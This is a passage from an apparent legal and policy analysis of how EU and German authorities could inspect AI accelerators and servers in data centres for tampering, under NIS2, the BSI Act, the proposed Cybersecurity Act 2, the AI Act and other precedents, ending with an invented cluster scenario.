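Section 14 also partly addresses the fear that a state would hoard the flaws it finds. The bill that the Bundestag debated restricts the use of test findings to a short list of the BSI's tasks. The list does not include the BSI's task of helping the domestic intelligence services and military counter-intelligence assess information. Section 5 separately requires the BSI to pass on vulnerabilities that people report to it, so that the maker can fix them.

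Section 41 lets the Interior Ministry forbid the operator of a critical installation from using a manufacturer's critical components if their use would probably harm public order or security. The ministry must consult the Foreign Office and the ministry responsible for the sector, but it does not need their agreement. It can extend the ban to every operator in the country, and filing a lawsuit does not suspend it.

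The ministry can consider whether a foreign government controls the manufacturer or can force it to cooperate, whether the manufacturer has taken part in harmful activities, and whether there are other grounds for distrust. A laboratory finding could support such a case, but the section does not require one. *Stellungnahme NIS2UmsuCG Kritische Komponenten*, a comment on an earlier draft by the German energy industry association BDEW, argues that bans would in practice rest on what the intelligence services already knew about a manufacturer, so making operators report their components would add paperwork but not security. Under the final version, operators register only the types of critical components they use and report changes once a year.

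Section 41 covers AI hardware, such as accelerators, only if the Interior Ministry has listed the component as critical in an ordinance for its sector, under section 56. The operator must also run a critical installation. When the law passed, the threshold for a commercial data centre was 3.5 megawatts of contracted power, enough for at most 35 racks at 100 kilowatts each. Most data centres that rent out large AI clusters would exceed that threshold.

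The threat of a ban can be enough to get equipment removed. In 2024, under an older version of this power, Germany's mobile operators agreed by contract to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. The government never had to issue a formal order or show that any particular device was unsafe.

Another bill in the Bundestag would give the BSI and the federal police more ways to stop large cyberattacks. A response from the German digital industry association, Bitkom's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), discusses changes to other sections of the BSI Act, so the bill does not seem to affect the powers described here.

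### Visits to cloud and data-centre companies

NIS2 gives regulators throughout the EU their clearest right to enter a data centre. Large providers of cloud and data-centre services normally count as "essential" entities. A provider is large if it has at least 250 employees, or if its annual turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. Under Article 32, a national authority can:

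- inspect the premises, including through random checks
- order regular security audits, or a special one after an incident
- scan the provider's systems for weaknesses
- demand documents, data and proof that security policies are in force.

Inspectors do not need prior suspicion. Germany implements this in section 61 of its BSI Act, which requires a company to let the BSI into its business premises during normal working hours.

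Medium-sized providers are usually "important" entities, which face lighter supervision under Article 33. The authority can visit them only after it receives evidence or another indication that they may be breaking the rules. A tip from a security service could presumably be enough, but if the intelligence was secret, the company would have trouble disputing the reason for the visit.

Inspectors check how well the operator manages its risks, including the security of its supply chain. A 2024 EU regulation requires cloud and data-centre providers to have a process for obtaining information about the hardware and software components of the equipment they buy, and for checking that the delivered equipment meets their security requirements. They must also document the results. An inspector could therefore ask a cloud company whether it ran attestation on its new GPUs, how many failed, and what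 happened to those.

Regulators can make this useful check under existing law. But Article 32 does not mention taking equipment away or destroying a $31,000 accelerator to photograph its circuits. If inspectors doubt the hardware, they can order an audit and give the company binding instructions. An essential entity that breaks its security duties faces a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

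### Buying a product and taking it apart

EU law provides for destructive testing elsewhere, in Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance. It covers the authorities that check whether products on sale meet EU rules. Article 14 requires member states to give these authorities the power to make unannounced inspections, demand technical documents and access to embedded software, and enter premises that a manufacturer, importer or distributor uses for business. They can also acquire samples "under a cover identity" and reverse-engineer them.

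In voluntary testing, a manufacturer that knows which device is going to the laboratory can make sure that device is clean. Secret purchases prevent this, as long as the manufacturer mistakes the laboratory for an ordinary customer. But a secret purchase, like any random sample, would almost certainly miss a server that someone had altered for one ministry.

These powers are of little use for the security of AI servers until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's general cybersecurity rules start to apply. Authorities can reverse-engineer a product only to find out whether it breaks a law that applies to it. At present they can check a server against rules on electrical safety or radio interference, for example. From December 2027, an authority that gives reasons can also demand the data it needs to assess how a manufacturer designed and produced a device. Manufacturers will probably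 contest how much of a chip's design this covers.

Customs officers can hold a suspicious shipment at the border. The market surveillance authority then has four working days to ask for a longer hold. If it doesn't, customs releases the goods unless there is another reason to hold them. Four days is long enough to check paperwork and perhaps run attestation on a few machines, but far too short to examine a chip under a microscope.

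These powers apply to sellers of hardware rather than its users. Inspectors could search a distributor's warehouse in Rotterdam, but generally not the data centre of a customer using servers it had bought. Only the NIS2 authority would have a right to enter the data centre, and it lacks an express power to take samples. To remove a chip from a working cluster and dismantle it, a state would therefore need the operator's agreement, a court order in a criminal case, or a new law.

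### What the Cybersecurity Act 2 would add

The Commission's January 2026 proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2) would have the NIS2 authorities enforce its supply-chain rules. Under Article 114, they could make on-site inspections, "including random checks conducted by trained professionals". This would change little for large cloud companies, because NIS2 already uses the same words. It would change more for medium-sized companies, which authorities now inspect only after some sign of a breach.

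| Power | NIS2: essential entities | NIS2: important entities | CSA2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | At any time | After signs of a breach | At any time |
| Random checks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Current list of suppliers | Through a general request for information | Through a general request for information | Yes |
| Machine-readable list of components | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

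The list of components is the most important addition for hardware. An authority could ask what is in every product in the network, including "transitive dependencies" (parts inside other parts). For an AI cluster, this might mean the server, the optical module plugged into it and the laser inside the module. Many operators lack this information and would have to get it from suppliers, who may be reluctant to reveal where they buy.

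With such a list, an authority could quickly find every cloud company that uses a banned supplier's parts. If someone discovered a flaw in a product, the authority could also find out who had bought it. The list would not help it find a hardware Trojan, since nobody would declare one.

Inspectors could ask only for the data and documents they need to verify compliance with CSA2. If the Commission had not imposed any measure on AI servers, inspectors would have very little to verify in an AI cluster. The power would matter much more if the Commission had ordered cloud companies to test their hardware, because inspectors could then check whether the companies had run the tests and what the results were.

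Article 117 determines which country's authority is in charge. As under NIS2, cloud and data-centre companies answer to the state where they have their main establishment, which is normally where they take most of their cybersecurity decisions. The Irish authority would therefore supervise a cluster in northern Sweden that belongs to a cloud company managed from Dublin. If Swedish officials became worried about the hardware, they would have to raise it with Ireland, and they could act under CSA2 only within the limits of an Irish request.

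Article 116 sets out how authorities must help each other. Ireland could ask Sweden to inspect the site on its behalf, and the two could agree to visit together. Sweden could refuse if its authority lacked the legal competence, the request was disproportionate, or the inspection would harm Sweden's essential interests in national security, public security or defence. Before refusing, it would have to consult the other authorities involved and, if one of the states asked, the Commission.

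The national-security exception is most likely to matter at the most sensitive sites. If the Swedish cluster also did work for the armed forces, Sweden might well refuse to let anyone report on its hardware to another country. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so Sweden could still pass its own law on inspecting such sites, provided that it respected EU law.

### Could a security service do the enforcing?

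Article 112 of CSA2 does not mention security services, but it makes it hard for one to act as the inspecting authority. The authority must be fully impartial and free from outside influence, and may "neither seek nor take instructions from any other public authority". VSSE would fail this test in its present form because it answers to the justice minister and Belgium's National Security Council sets its priorities.

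A government might try to get round the rule by creating an independent inspection unit inside its security service. It would first have to make the unit an NIS2 authority, because CSA2 gives the work to NIS2 authorities. The unit would also have to be independent in its structure, not just in its daily decisions. This would be hard to show if it shared a director, a budget and a building with intelligence officers.

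However, a strict reading would also disqualify several civilian agencies. The BSI comes under the Interior Ministry, and France's ANSSI and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium come under their countries' prime ministers. Governments therefore have a good reason to ask for a softer rule, perhaps one that forbids instructions only in individual cases. Depending on its wording, such a rule might also let an intelligence body qualify.

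Denmark provides a precedent for this. Its Centre for Cyber Security was part of the military intelligence service until a reorganisation in 2024. While there, it had regulatory powers over telecoms companies and ordered the network operator TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment.

Article 112 would stop a security service from giving the authority orders, but the service could still give it information. VSSE could tell the Belgian regulator which server looked suspicious, and the regulator would decide whether to inspect it. This lets the regulator use the intelligence while leaving the decision with an official whom a court can hold to account.

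### The Estonian Huawei case

The EU's Court of Justice is now considering how much evidence a government needs before it excludes equipment. In 2022 the Estonian telecoms company Elisa Eesti applied to use Huawei hardware and software in its networks. Estonia's technical regulator, the TTJA, refused permission because it considered the technology a security risk, according to *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*, by the law firm Cobalt. Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash* reports that Elisa could not keep its existing equipment past set deadlines or introduce new 5G technology without approval. Elisa sued, and the court in Tallinn asked the Court of Justice how EU law applies.

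On 19 March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave an opinion in Case C-354/24, which the Court summarises in *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). Ćapeta thinks a member state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security, but cannot rely on a general suspicion. The state must assess how the operator would use the particular equipment and what risks that brings, and a court must be able to review whether the decision is proportionate.

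The opinion does not bind the judges, and as of early December 2026 they do not appear to have ruled. Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* says the opinion may still considerably influence EU cybersecurity policy.

A government could meet Ćapeta's test without opening the device. A "specific assessment" of a Huawei base station might cover where it sits in the network, who can update it and what an attacker could do with it. The test would still be more demanding than the approach of a Swedish court that upheld a Huawei ban in 2021. The Jordan Times' *Swedish court confirms Huawei 5G ban* quotes the judge, Ulrika Melin, as saying that "only the security police and the military" together had a full picture of the threats to Sweden. If judges defer that much to the security services, a company has almost no way to contest a ban. Huawei pointed out at the time that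 nobody had produced evidence of wrongdoing.

The same reasoning might not apply to an AI company's accelerators. Ćapeta's analysis draws on the European Electronic Communications Code, which regulates telecoms networks, including their security. According to Covington's *CJEU Advocate General Indicates That Communications Network Operators Can Lawfully Be Required* (2026), Ćapeta found that the code applies to Estonia's permit system even though the system serves national security. AI clusters are not telecoms networks, so a government that banned a brand of accelerator would have to defend the ban under other rules. The safer assumption is that the courts would again ask for evidence about the particular equipment.

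Ćapeta's opinion also regards a ban as a limit on how a company uses its property, not as a seizure, so the state owes no compensation in principle unless a national court finds the burden disproportionately heavy. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that in June, after the opinion, a Copenhagen court awarded TDC NET damages because the removal "went beyond regulation". The award is compatible with the opinion, which leaves national courts to judge whether a particular burden is too heavy. A government that orders a company to remove $310 million worth of accelerators should expect a much larger claim.

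### Who escapes

The most important gap in NIS2 is its coverage of laboratories that train models on their own private clusters, because it leaves out in-house data centres. Germany's version also covers most organisations only if they offer goods or services to others for payment. A laboratory that trained a model in secret for its owner's use might have no NIS2 duties.

Selling access to the model could change this, because NIS2's definition of cloud computing includes software that customers use over the internet. A developer that sells its model this way might therefore count as a cloud provider. Its duties would then cover the systems it uses for its own operations as well as those that serve customers, and a regulator could ask to see the training cluster. The developer could try to avoid this by putting the cluster in a separate subsidiary. Germany also lets companies disregard activities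 that are a negligible part of their business, so a large manufacturer with a small AI service might stay outside the cloud rules.

Some laboratories would qualify as research organisations, which NIS2 covers if their main goal is applied research for commercial use. They are normally "important" entities, so the authority would need some sign of a breach before it visited. This definition excludes universities, but a member state can choose to include them.

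NIS2 also has size thresholds that suit AI poorly. It usually covers a company that has at least 50 employees, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A new, independent cloud company could own thousands of accelerators but have only 30 employees and no revenue. It would be outside the rules before customers' data arrived, when inspectors could most easily check its servers.

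Military and intelligence agencies are also exempt, and member states can exempt companies that serve only those agencies. This is understandable, because few governments would let a civilian regulator inspect a defence computing centre. But it takes some of Europe's most sensitive AI hardware out of the ordinary system and leaves its security to internal checks that outsiders cannot judge.

Chips that never go on sale are another problem. The BSI can examine products that are on the market or intended for it. That would not normally include an accelerator that a company designs and uses only in its own buildings. The market surveillance rules have the same limit. The BSI could still visit a company that NIS2 covers, but it could not buy a sample of the chip.

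Police can search a private laboratory with a warrant if they suspect a crime, and export officials can investigate if it sends controlled goods abroad. VSSE could also seek permission to enter a Belgian laboratory secretly if it suspected a foreign spy there. The state can therefore enter a private laboratory's AI cluster when it already has a specific suspicion, but it usually has no right to make routine inspections that might reveal grounds for suspicion.

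## Could an EU body inspect, and what new law would it need?

No EU body has a general right to enter a private data centre and examine its AI hardware. ENISA has technical expertise but no power to enter premises. The European Commission can enter companies' premises under several EU laws, but none of those laws is about tampered chips.

The EU can already inspect machines it owns. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers with member states, owns JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 NVIDIA accelerators. As the owner, it could have them tested without any new law. The EU could also make inspections a condition of its funding for the planned AI gigafactories.

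### ENISA as an invited guest

ENISA currently advises governments, supports cooperation between national incident-response teams and drafts certification schemes. The proposed Cybersecurity Act 2 (CSA2) would give it more operational work. *Strengthening EU cyber resilience*, an overview by the law firm CMS, lists early alerts, collections of verified threat intelligence and a helpdesk for ransomware victims.

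The NIS2 amendments that accompany CSA2 would add an Article 37a, under which ENISA would analyse cross-border risks, recommend joint examination teams and, on request, take part in joint supervisory actions. If Irish and Swedish regulators visited a data centre together, for example, they could ask ENISA to send someone who understands remote attestation. But the right to enter would still come from national law, and ENISA could not start a visit itself.

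Some governments are uneasy about even this supporting role. At the ministers' debate in June 2026, Hungary, Finland and Estonia insisted that ENISA should mainly support member states, according to Agence Europe. The Council of the EU reports that several governments also questioned a plan for each country to send ENISA two experts, or 54 in total.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will give the Commission a stronger power over products. If a product seems to break the act and poses a significant cybersecurity risk, the Commission must first alert the national authorities. If they do not act effectively and the matter is urgent, Article 56 lets the Commission do its own evaluation of the product, with ENISA's help, and then restrict or withdraw it throughout the EU. An AI server could be such a product, but the article does not let EU officials enter a customer's data centre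 to get one.

### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any other information it needs to check a developer's compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

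These powers cover hardware only indirectly. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The Commission could therefore ask such a developer who made its servers, how it checked the firmware on delivery, and who can use the management controllers. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

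Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 gives officials the right to enter a building, open a server or remove a chip. Read broadly, "technical means" might include a supervised session on the developer's own cluster, but it could hardly include removing a chip.

Article 75 of the AI Act comes closer to a right of entry. Its 2024 text gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including unannounced visits, over an AI system if the same company developed the system and the model behind it. But the article would be a weak basis for a hardware inspection, because officials can use these powers only to check the act's rules for such systems, and because the Commission's proposed amendments to the act, on which negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, rewrote the article.

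The AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The Commission can interview companies' employees during investigations, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This channel may be the most useful tool for hardware, since a technician who replaces circuit boards could notice something that no document mentions. As of early December 2026, the Commission's first demands for information do not seem to have led to a fine or a formal Article 92 evaluation.

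The AI Act's big advantage over national powers of entry is that its duties depend on where a developer offers a model, not on where the servers are. So a company that trains a model in the Gulf and sells it in the EU must still answer the Commission's questions about its servers. The act does not cover a model that the developer never offers in the EU, or AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

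### What the treaties allow

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) cites Advocate General Ćapeta's opinion on the Estonian Huawei case in support of this limit. According to Ćapeta, the EU has no power to decide what a member state's security requires or how to protect it.

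A government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain ordered phone companies to pass bulk data to its intelligence agencies. The EU can therefore regulate what companies do even when a government's aim is national security. For example, the EU could set rules for the owner of an AI cluster, but it could not tell Belgium's security service which clusters to investigate.

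Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. *Quo Vadis, CSA2*, an article by the Austrian law firm DORDA, cites two tobacco cases that show the limits. In 2000 the EU Court of Justice annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade. In 2006 it upheld a narrower ban. That year it also rejected a British challenge to the creation of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so Article 114 can be the basis for an agency as well as for rules.

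A law on hardware inspection could pass this test if it spared companies different inspections in each country. For example, a server that passed inspection in Spain would not need another in Germany. A law that only helped governments find spies would probably fail the test.

Article 346 TFEU lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. An EU inspector might therefore receive a cluster's serial numbers but not the intelligence that made the government suspicious.

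The 1958 *Meroni* cases also limit what the EU can delegate to its agencies. They concerned bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme, and the Court held that such bodies may receive clearly defined executive powers that a court can review, but not wide discretion over policy. In 2014 it allowed the EU's financial markets agency, ESMA, to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set detailed conditions. ESMA also inspects credit rating agencies on site.

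The EU could probably give ENISA a similar power to visit data centres and test hardware against published criteria, but it could hardly let ENISA decide which suppliers threaten Europe.

### The dispute over CSA2's legal basis

CSA2 rests entirely on Article 114, including its rules on high-risk suppliers. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act has the same legal basis. In the opening pages of *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission defends using Article 114 for CSA2 on the grounds that national approaches to supplier risk differ, so companies that operate in several countries face different requirements. It adds that supply-chain incidents cross borders, so one country's weak protection can expose its neighbours. Sweden similarly supports EU rules because it believes the voluntary 5G toolbox led to fragmentation.

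*Building on shaky foundations*, by the law firm CMS, accepts this reasoning for ENISA and certification but not for the supplier rules. It argues that the Commission is conducting foreign and security policy when it assesses a country's laws, record of cyberattacks and willingness to cooperate. Governments kept the 5G toolbox non-binding partly because they doubted that the EU had the power to impose such rules, and CSA2 would make them binding without settling that doubt. DORDA adds that identifying a security risk requires political and legal judgement, so such a risk is not an objective fact.

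CMS also expects companies to avoid certain suppliers as soon as the law exists, for fear of a later ban. Those suppliers could lose customers without having a Commission decision to challenge. If the Commission did make a decision, some of its reasons might be secret. CMS would prefer binding technical rules and a stronger but voluntary system for judging countries and suppliers.

A 2009 Court ruling gives the Commission a useful precedent. The Court upheld a law that made phone companies store customer data, even though the law's purpose was to help investigate serious crime. It held that Article 114's predecessor was a valid basis because the law regulated what companies did, not what the police did with the data. CSA2 likewise regulates what companies buy. But unlike CSA2, the earlier law did not require EU officials to judge foreign governments, so the ruling only partly supports the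 Commission.

If Parliament accepts the governments' decision to drop country designation, CSA2 would lose the part that CMS finds hardest to defend. The objections to the Commission's wide discretion and to secret evidence would remain. The change would also weaken the Commission's argument that only the EU can effectively identify countries of concern.

National parliaments have objected too. In a reasoned opinion, a parliament argues that the EU should leave a matter to member states. At least three reached the Council in May, from the French Senate (*Reasoned opinion on the application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality*, 2026), the Parliament of the Czech Republic and the Italian Chamber of Deputies. The Commission must review a proposal if parliaments with 18 of the 54 votes object, and these three have at most four.

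According to Jones Day, the Council's lawyers had not finished their own opinion on the legal basis by July. Freshfields' *Cybersecurity Act 2.0* (2026) says negotiations between Parliament and the governments could start in early 2027. It also notes that the draft lists cloud computing and semiconductors among areas of particular concern, so AI hardware could become an early target of the supplier rules.

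An EU law on testing devices would have a firmer basis than the January version of CSA2. Much like EU product-safety law, it would have inspectors apply the same technical criteria to every server, whichever country its maker came from, so the Commission would not need to judge a foreign government.

### Nuclear inspectors with a treaty of their own

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, gives EU officials their widest right of entry. Under its 1957 treaty, the Commission must make sure nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Operators describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of their material. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find, and they can do this without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

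Inspectors can go to any place, see any data and speak to any person connected with the material, as far as their task requires. The host government can send officials with them if this does not delay the visit. If someone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If that would be too slow, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

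The Commission can impose severe sanctions. In 1990, it put a German fuel company under outside administration for four months after the company mistakenly shipped uranium to the United States, and the Court upheld the decision. The Commission can even take nuclear material away, which is easier to justify because the treaty makes Euratom the legal owner of fissile material in civilian use.

The EU does not own companies' AI accelerators, and no treaty gives its officials rights over them like those Euratom inspectors have over nuclear material. All 27 governments would have to agree to a new treaty, and every country would have to ratify it. Even Euratom inspectors must stay away from material being processed for defence or kept in a military establishment, and a treaty for AI hardware would very likely have the same exception.

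### Raids on companies

The Commission's competition inspectors arrive unannounced with a written decision that states what they are looking for and why. They can enter offices, examine business records on paper or computers, copy them and question staff. They can also seal a room overnight. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million because one of the inspectors' seals had been broken.

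If the company refuses to let inspectors in, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. Some countries require a court warrant first. The national court checks that the inspection decision is genuine and that the use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU courts can question whether the inspection is necessary.

Since 2023 the Commission has had almost the same powers to investigate foreign subsidies. On 23 April 2024 it raided the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Officials asked for employees' mailboxes stored on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries objected that handing them over could break Chinese law and asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision. The court's president refused in August 2024, and an appeal failed in March 2025. These rulings were only interim, but they suggest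 that foreign law does not automatically excuse a European subsidiary from producing data held abroad.

| | Euratom safeguards | Competition raids | Foreign-subsidy raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Routine | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | Signs that a foreign subsidy distorts the EU market |
| Right of entry | Places, data and people connected with nuclear material | Business premises, and homes with a court's permission | Business premises in the EU; elsewhere only with the company's consent and no objection from the government |
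| Role of courts | President of the Court of Justice can order entry | National courts control the use of force; EU courts review the decision | As for competition |
| Sanction | From a warning to loss of the material | Up to 1% of turnover for obstruction | Up to 1% of turnover for obstruction |

The rules for both kinds of raid also allow daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could pay almost €1.4 million for each day it kept inspectors out.

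The subsidy rules are the more useful precedent because they rest partly on Article 114. They show that an internal-market law can give EU officials a right to enter premises without a new treaty. But the raids are designed to find documents. The Nuctech inspectors were looking for evidence of subsidies, not back doors in scanners, and the law has no provision for taking equipment away to dismantle it.

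### How courts protect business premises

The right to respect for private life and the home gives companies some protection from official searches. In a 2002 case about French road builders, the European Court of Human Rights held that this right can cover a company's offices. It found a violation because French officials had wide search powers, needed no warrant and faced too few other restrictions.

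An inspection does not always need a warrant if a court can fully review it afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in 2015 in a case about Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company. It still annulled two of the three inspection decisions, because Commission officials had told the inspectors before the first raid about a separate suspicion that the first inspection decision did not mention. Officials who came to check firmware would similarly have to avoid searching for evidence of something else, such as a tax offence.

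In 2023 the Court also annulled inspection decisions against French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews that had made it suspicious. If a tip from a security service led to a targeted inspection of an AI cluster, the authority would need a record of the tip that a judge could examine.

### What an inspection law would have to contain

A joint design is probably the most practical. National inspectors would enter the building, ENISA would provide expertise and the Commission would deal with manufacturers that sell throughout the EU. This would require fewer new EU powers than a corps of Commission inspectors.

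| Provision | A workable rule | EU or national law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clusters above a set computing capacity | EU for commercial sites; national for defence and intelligence sites |
| Trigger | Random checks, plus visits on recorded grounds | EU |
| Entry | Access to server rooms and stores, with the operator's staff handling the equipment | EU right; national police enforce it |
| Samples | A limited number of chips, paid for by the authority | EU |
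| Design files | Reference data for the exact version under test | EU |
| Secrecy | No use of findings for spying; flaws go to the manufacturer | EU, with national rules on classified information |
| Intelligence | Security services may give tips but not orders | National, within EU rules on fair procedure |
| Judicial control | A warrant if the operator refuses entry | National courts, under EU minimum rules |
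| Appeal | Fast review of bans and seizures | EU courts for EU decisions; national courts for national ones |
| Sanctions | Fines based on turnover for refusing entry or hiding chips | EU maximum; national authorities impose most fines |
| Liability | Compensation for damage and unjustified delay | Both |

Deciding whom the law covers would be harder than it looks in the table. A threshold based on computing capacity would cover a new cloud company that owns thousands of accelerators but has too few employees to fall under NIS2. It would also cover a private laboratory that trains models only for its owner. But if the laboratory sells nothing, the internal-market argument for covering it is weak, so governments might need national laws to do so.

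The trigger for an inspection has to be specific enough for a court to review. CSA2's test for a fast-track risk assessment is whether there is "sufficient reason to believe" that a significant threat exists, and Freshfields reports that several governments find this too vague. An inspection law could instead list grounds such as a failed attestation, a mismatched serial number or a chip that stops responding to location checks. Random inspections would need no such ground, but the authority should be able to prove that it chose the sites at random.

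The clearest saving from EU law is in sampling. If each of the 27 member states dismantled the 299 chips needed for a good chance of finding a fault that affects one in 100, they would destroy 8,073 chips, worth about $250 million. One EU programme could draw a single random sample from the whole market for about $9 million. An EU-wide sample would be less likely to detect tampering aimed at a single country, so national authorities would still need the power to take extra samples.

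Access to the design files would be the most disputed issue. The Nuctech rulings suggest that the Commission can demand files stored abroad from a company's European subsidiary, but NVIDIA's sales staff in Europe may have no access to chip layouts. The law could instead make handing over the files a condition of selling accelerators to sensitive sites. This would put pressure on NVIDIA only if European buyers were prepared to go without its chips. NVIDIA might be more willing to let inspectors compare their chip images with the files in a room it controls.

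Intelligence would have to come from national services, because the EU has no spy agency. Its intelligence centre, INTCEN, mostly analyses what member states choose to share. Hungarian immigration law is an example of how not to use such information. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, writes that the security agencies' opinions bind the immigration authority, although neither it nor the foreigner concerned learns the reasons. A judge can read the secret file, but this does not let the foreigner answer the allegations.

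The Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that an EU citizen refused entry to Britain must be told at least the essence of the grounds. Companies also have a right to an effective remedy. An inspection law could let the authority hide its source, but the operator would need to know, for example, that officials suspect the firmware of a particular network card. The authority would also have to reach its own conclusion rather than simply carry out a security service's wishes.

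Evidence from EU inspections could also help national governments. In the Estonian Huawei case, Ćapeta considered that national authorities may draw on risk assessments by EU institutions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A small country without its own chip laboratory could use a joint team's findings to justify a ban and still decide for itself what its security requires.

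A company that loses money because of an inspection cannot count on compensation under existing law. The EU normally pays for damage only if one of its bodies has committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law, so it would not usually compensate a company for a lawful test that left its cluster idle. National rules vary, and the Danish court that ruled on the removal of Huawei equipment awarded TDC NET about $12 million, Xu reports. An inspection law could set a fixed payment for each destroyed chip and for delays beyond a legal deadline.

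Joint teams also make it harder to establish who is at fault. If a developer's model leaked after a visit by Irish, Swedish and ENISA officials, the developer might never find out which of them was responsible. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem involving Europol, the EU's police agency. It held that Europol and a member state can each be liable for the full damage when data leaks during their joint work, and that the victim does not have to prove which of them caused it. An inspection law could adopt the same rule.

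## What inspections would add to export controls and supplier checks

A new inspection law would take years to negotiate, and it would give officials access that companies have good reason to fear. It is worth the trouble only if inspectors would find problems that other officials miss. Each existing regime deals with a different question:

| Regime | Question asked | Who acts | When | Access to the device | Sanction | Main blind spot |
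|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Where may the goods go, and who may use them? | Licensing authorities and customs | Before shipment, with some checks afterwards | Rare, mostly to confirm that the goods are there | Fines, prison, loss of supply | Tampering |
| Supplier vetting | Could a foreign state control the maker? | Ministries; under CSA2, also the Commission | Before purchase, or when a ban starts | None needed | Bans, and fines for the user | Tampering with a trusted maker's equipment |
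| Certification | Does this version meet a security standard? | Laboratories and certification bodies | Usually before sale | Close, but to a sample | Loss of the certificate | The individual device that the buyer receives |
| Investment screening | Who is buying the company? | Ministers, with advice from security services | Before a takeover | None | Refusal or conditions | Anything the company itself buys |
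| Direct inspection | What is in the building now? | NIS2 authorities, or a new body | Any time after delivery | Direct, within legal limits | Orders and fines | Altered circuits, and events between visits |

NIS2 authorities can already visit large cloud companies. A new law would mainly extend these visits to private laboratories and small cloud companies, and give inspectors the right to take samples.

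### An invented cluster with four faults

Suppose a large cloud company runs 20,000 H100 accelerators in an EU member state, in 2,500 servers of eight. The company and everything that happens to it are invented. At the 2025 price, the chips cost about $620 million. Four things have gone wrong:

- A reseller's employee altered the firmware of the management controllers in 40 servers before delivery.
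- The network switches come from a manufacturer that a foreign government controls.
- Staff quietly shipped 500 of the chips abroad.
- A customer trained a very large model and told no authority.

If someone altered the firmware in 40 servers before delivery, export officials would still see genuine servers in the right country. A supplier review would clear the manufacturer, which did nothing wrong, and a certificate would describe the firmware that a laboratory tested, not the altered version. The operator has the best chance of catching the change, because EU rules already require cloud companies to check delivered equipment. The operator could find it on the day of delivery by comparing each controller's firmware with the manufacturer's version, but may never find it if it runs attestation only on the GPUs.

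An inspector could find the altered firmware on the first visit, though that might be a year after delivery. A random check of about 180 servers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 altered ones. A hacked controller can report a false version number, so the inspector would have to switch the sampled servers off and read their memory chips directly.

**Foreign-controlled switches.** Supplier vetting is the right way to deal with these switches, but it would be slow. Even if CSA2 were already law, its procedure would probably leave them in place for well over a year. A national ban could be quicker where a law like Germany's covers the component. An inspector would add little, because purchase records already show who made the switches, and using them breaks no rule until someone bans them. An inspection would help more with hidden parts, such as an optical module with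 another company's label.

**Missing chips.** If 500 chips were stolen, a location check could show within a day that they had stopped replying, but someone would have to go and find out why. An auditor who asked to see about 120 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Without a location check, an American end-use check could also expose the loss, but the company might wait years for one. European customs could find the chips only if they left the EU in a shipment that looked suspicious. Supplier vetting and certification would not detect the theft.

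EU rules require cloud companies to keep an accurate inventory of their equipment, so a European cybersecurity inspector could reasonably ask where 500 missing chips had gone, even though the inspector might not consider American export licences part of the job.

EU law does not ban large training runs, but a developer that plans to sell its model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H100s would reach that total in about 15 days. If the developer did not declare the run, inspectors who came for one randomly chosen week a year would have about a 6% chance of overlapping with it. Even then, they would see only busy racks unless they also examined job records or power readings.

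The Commission might learn of the model months later, when the developer released it, or sooner from a whistleblower. American officials would have a reason to investigate if the customer had a Chinese parent company, because the cloud company would then have needed a licence. Annual inspections are therefore a poor way to catch training runs, and no European law requires continuous monitoring.

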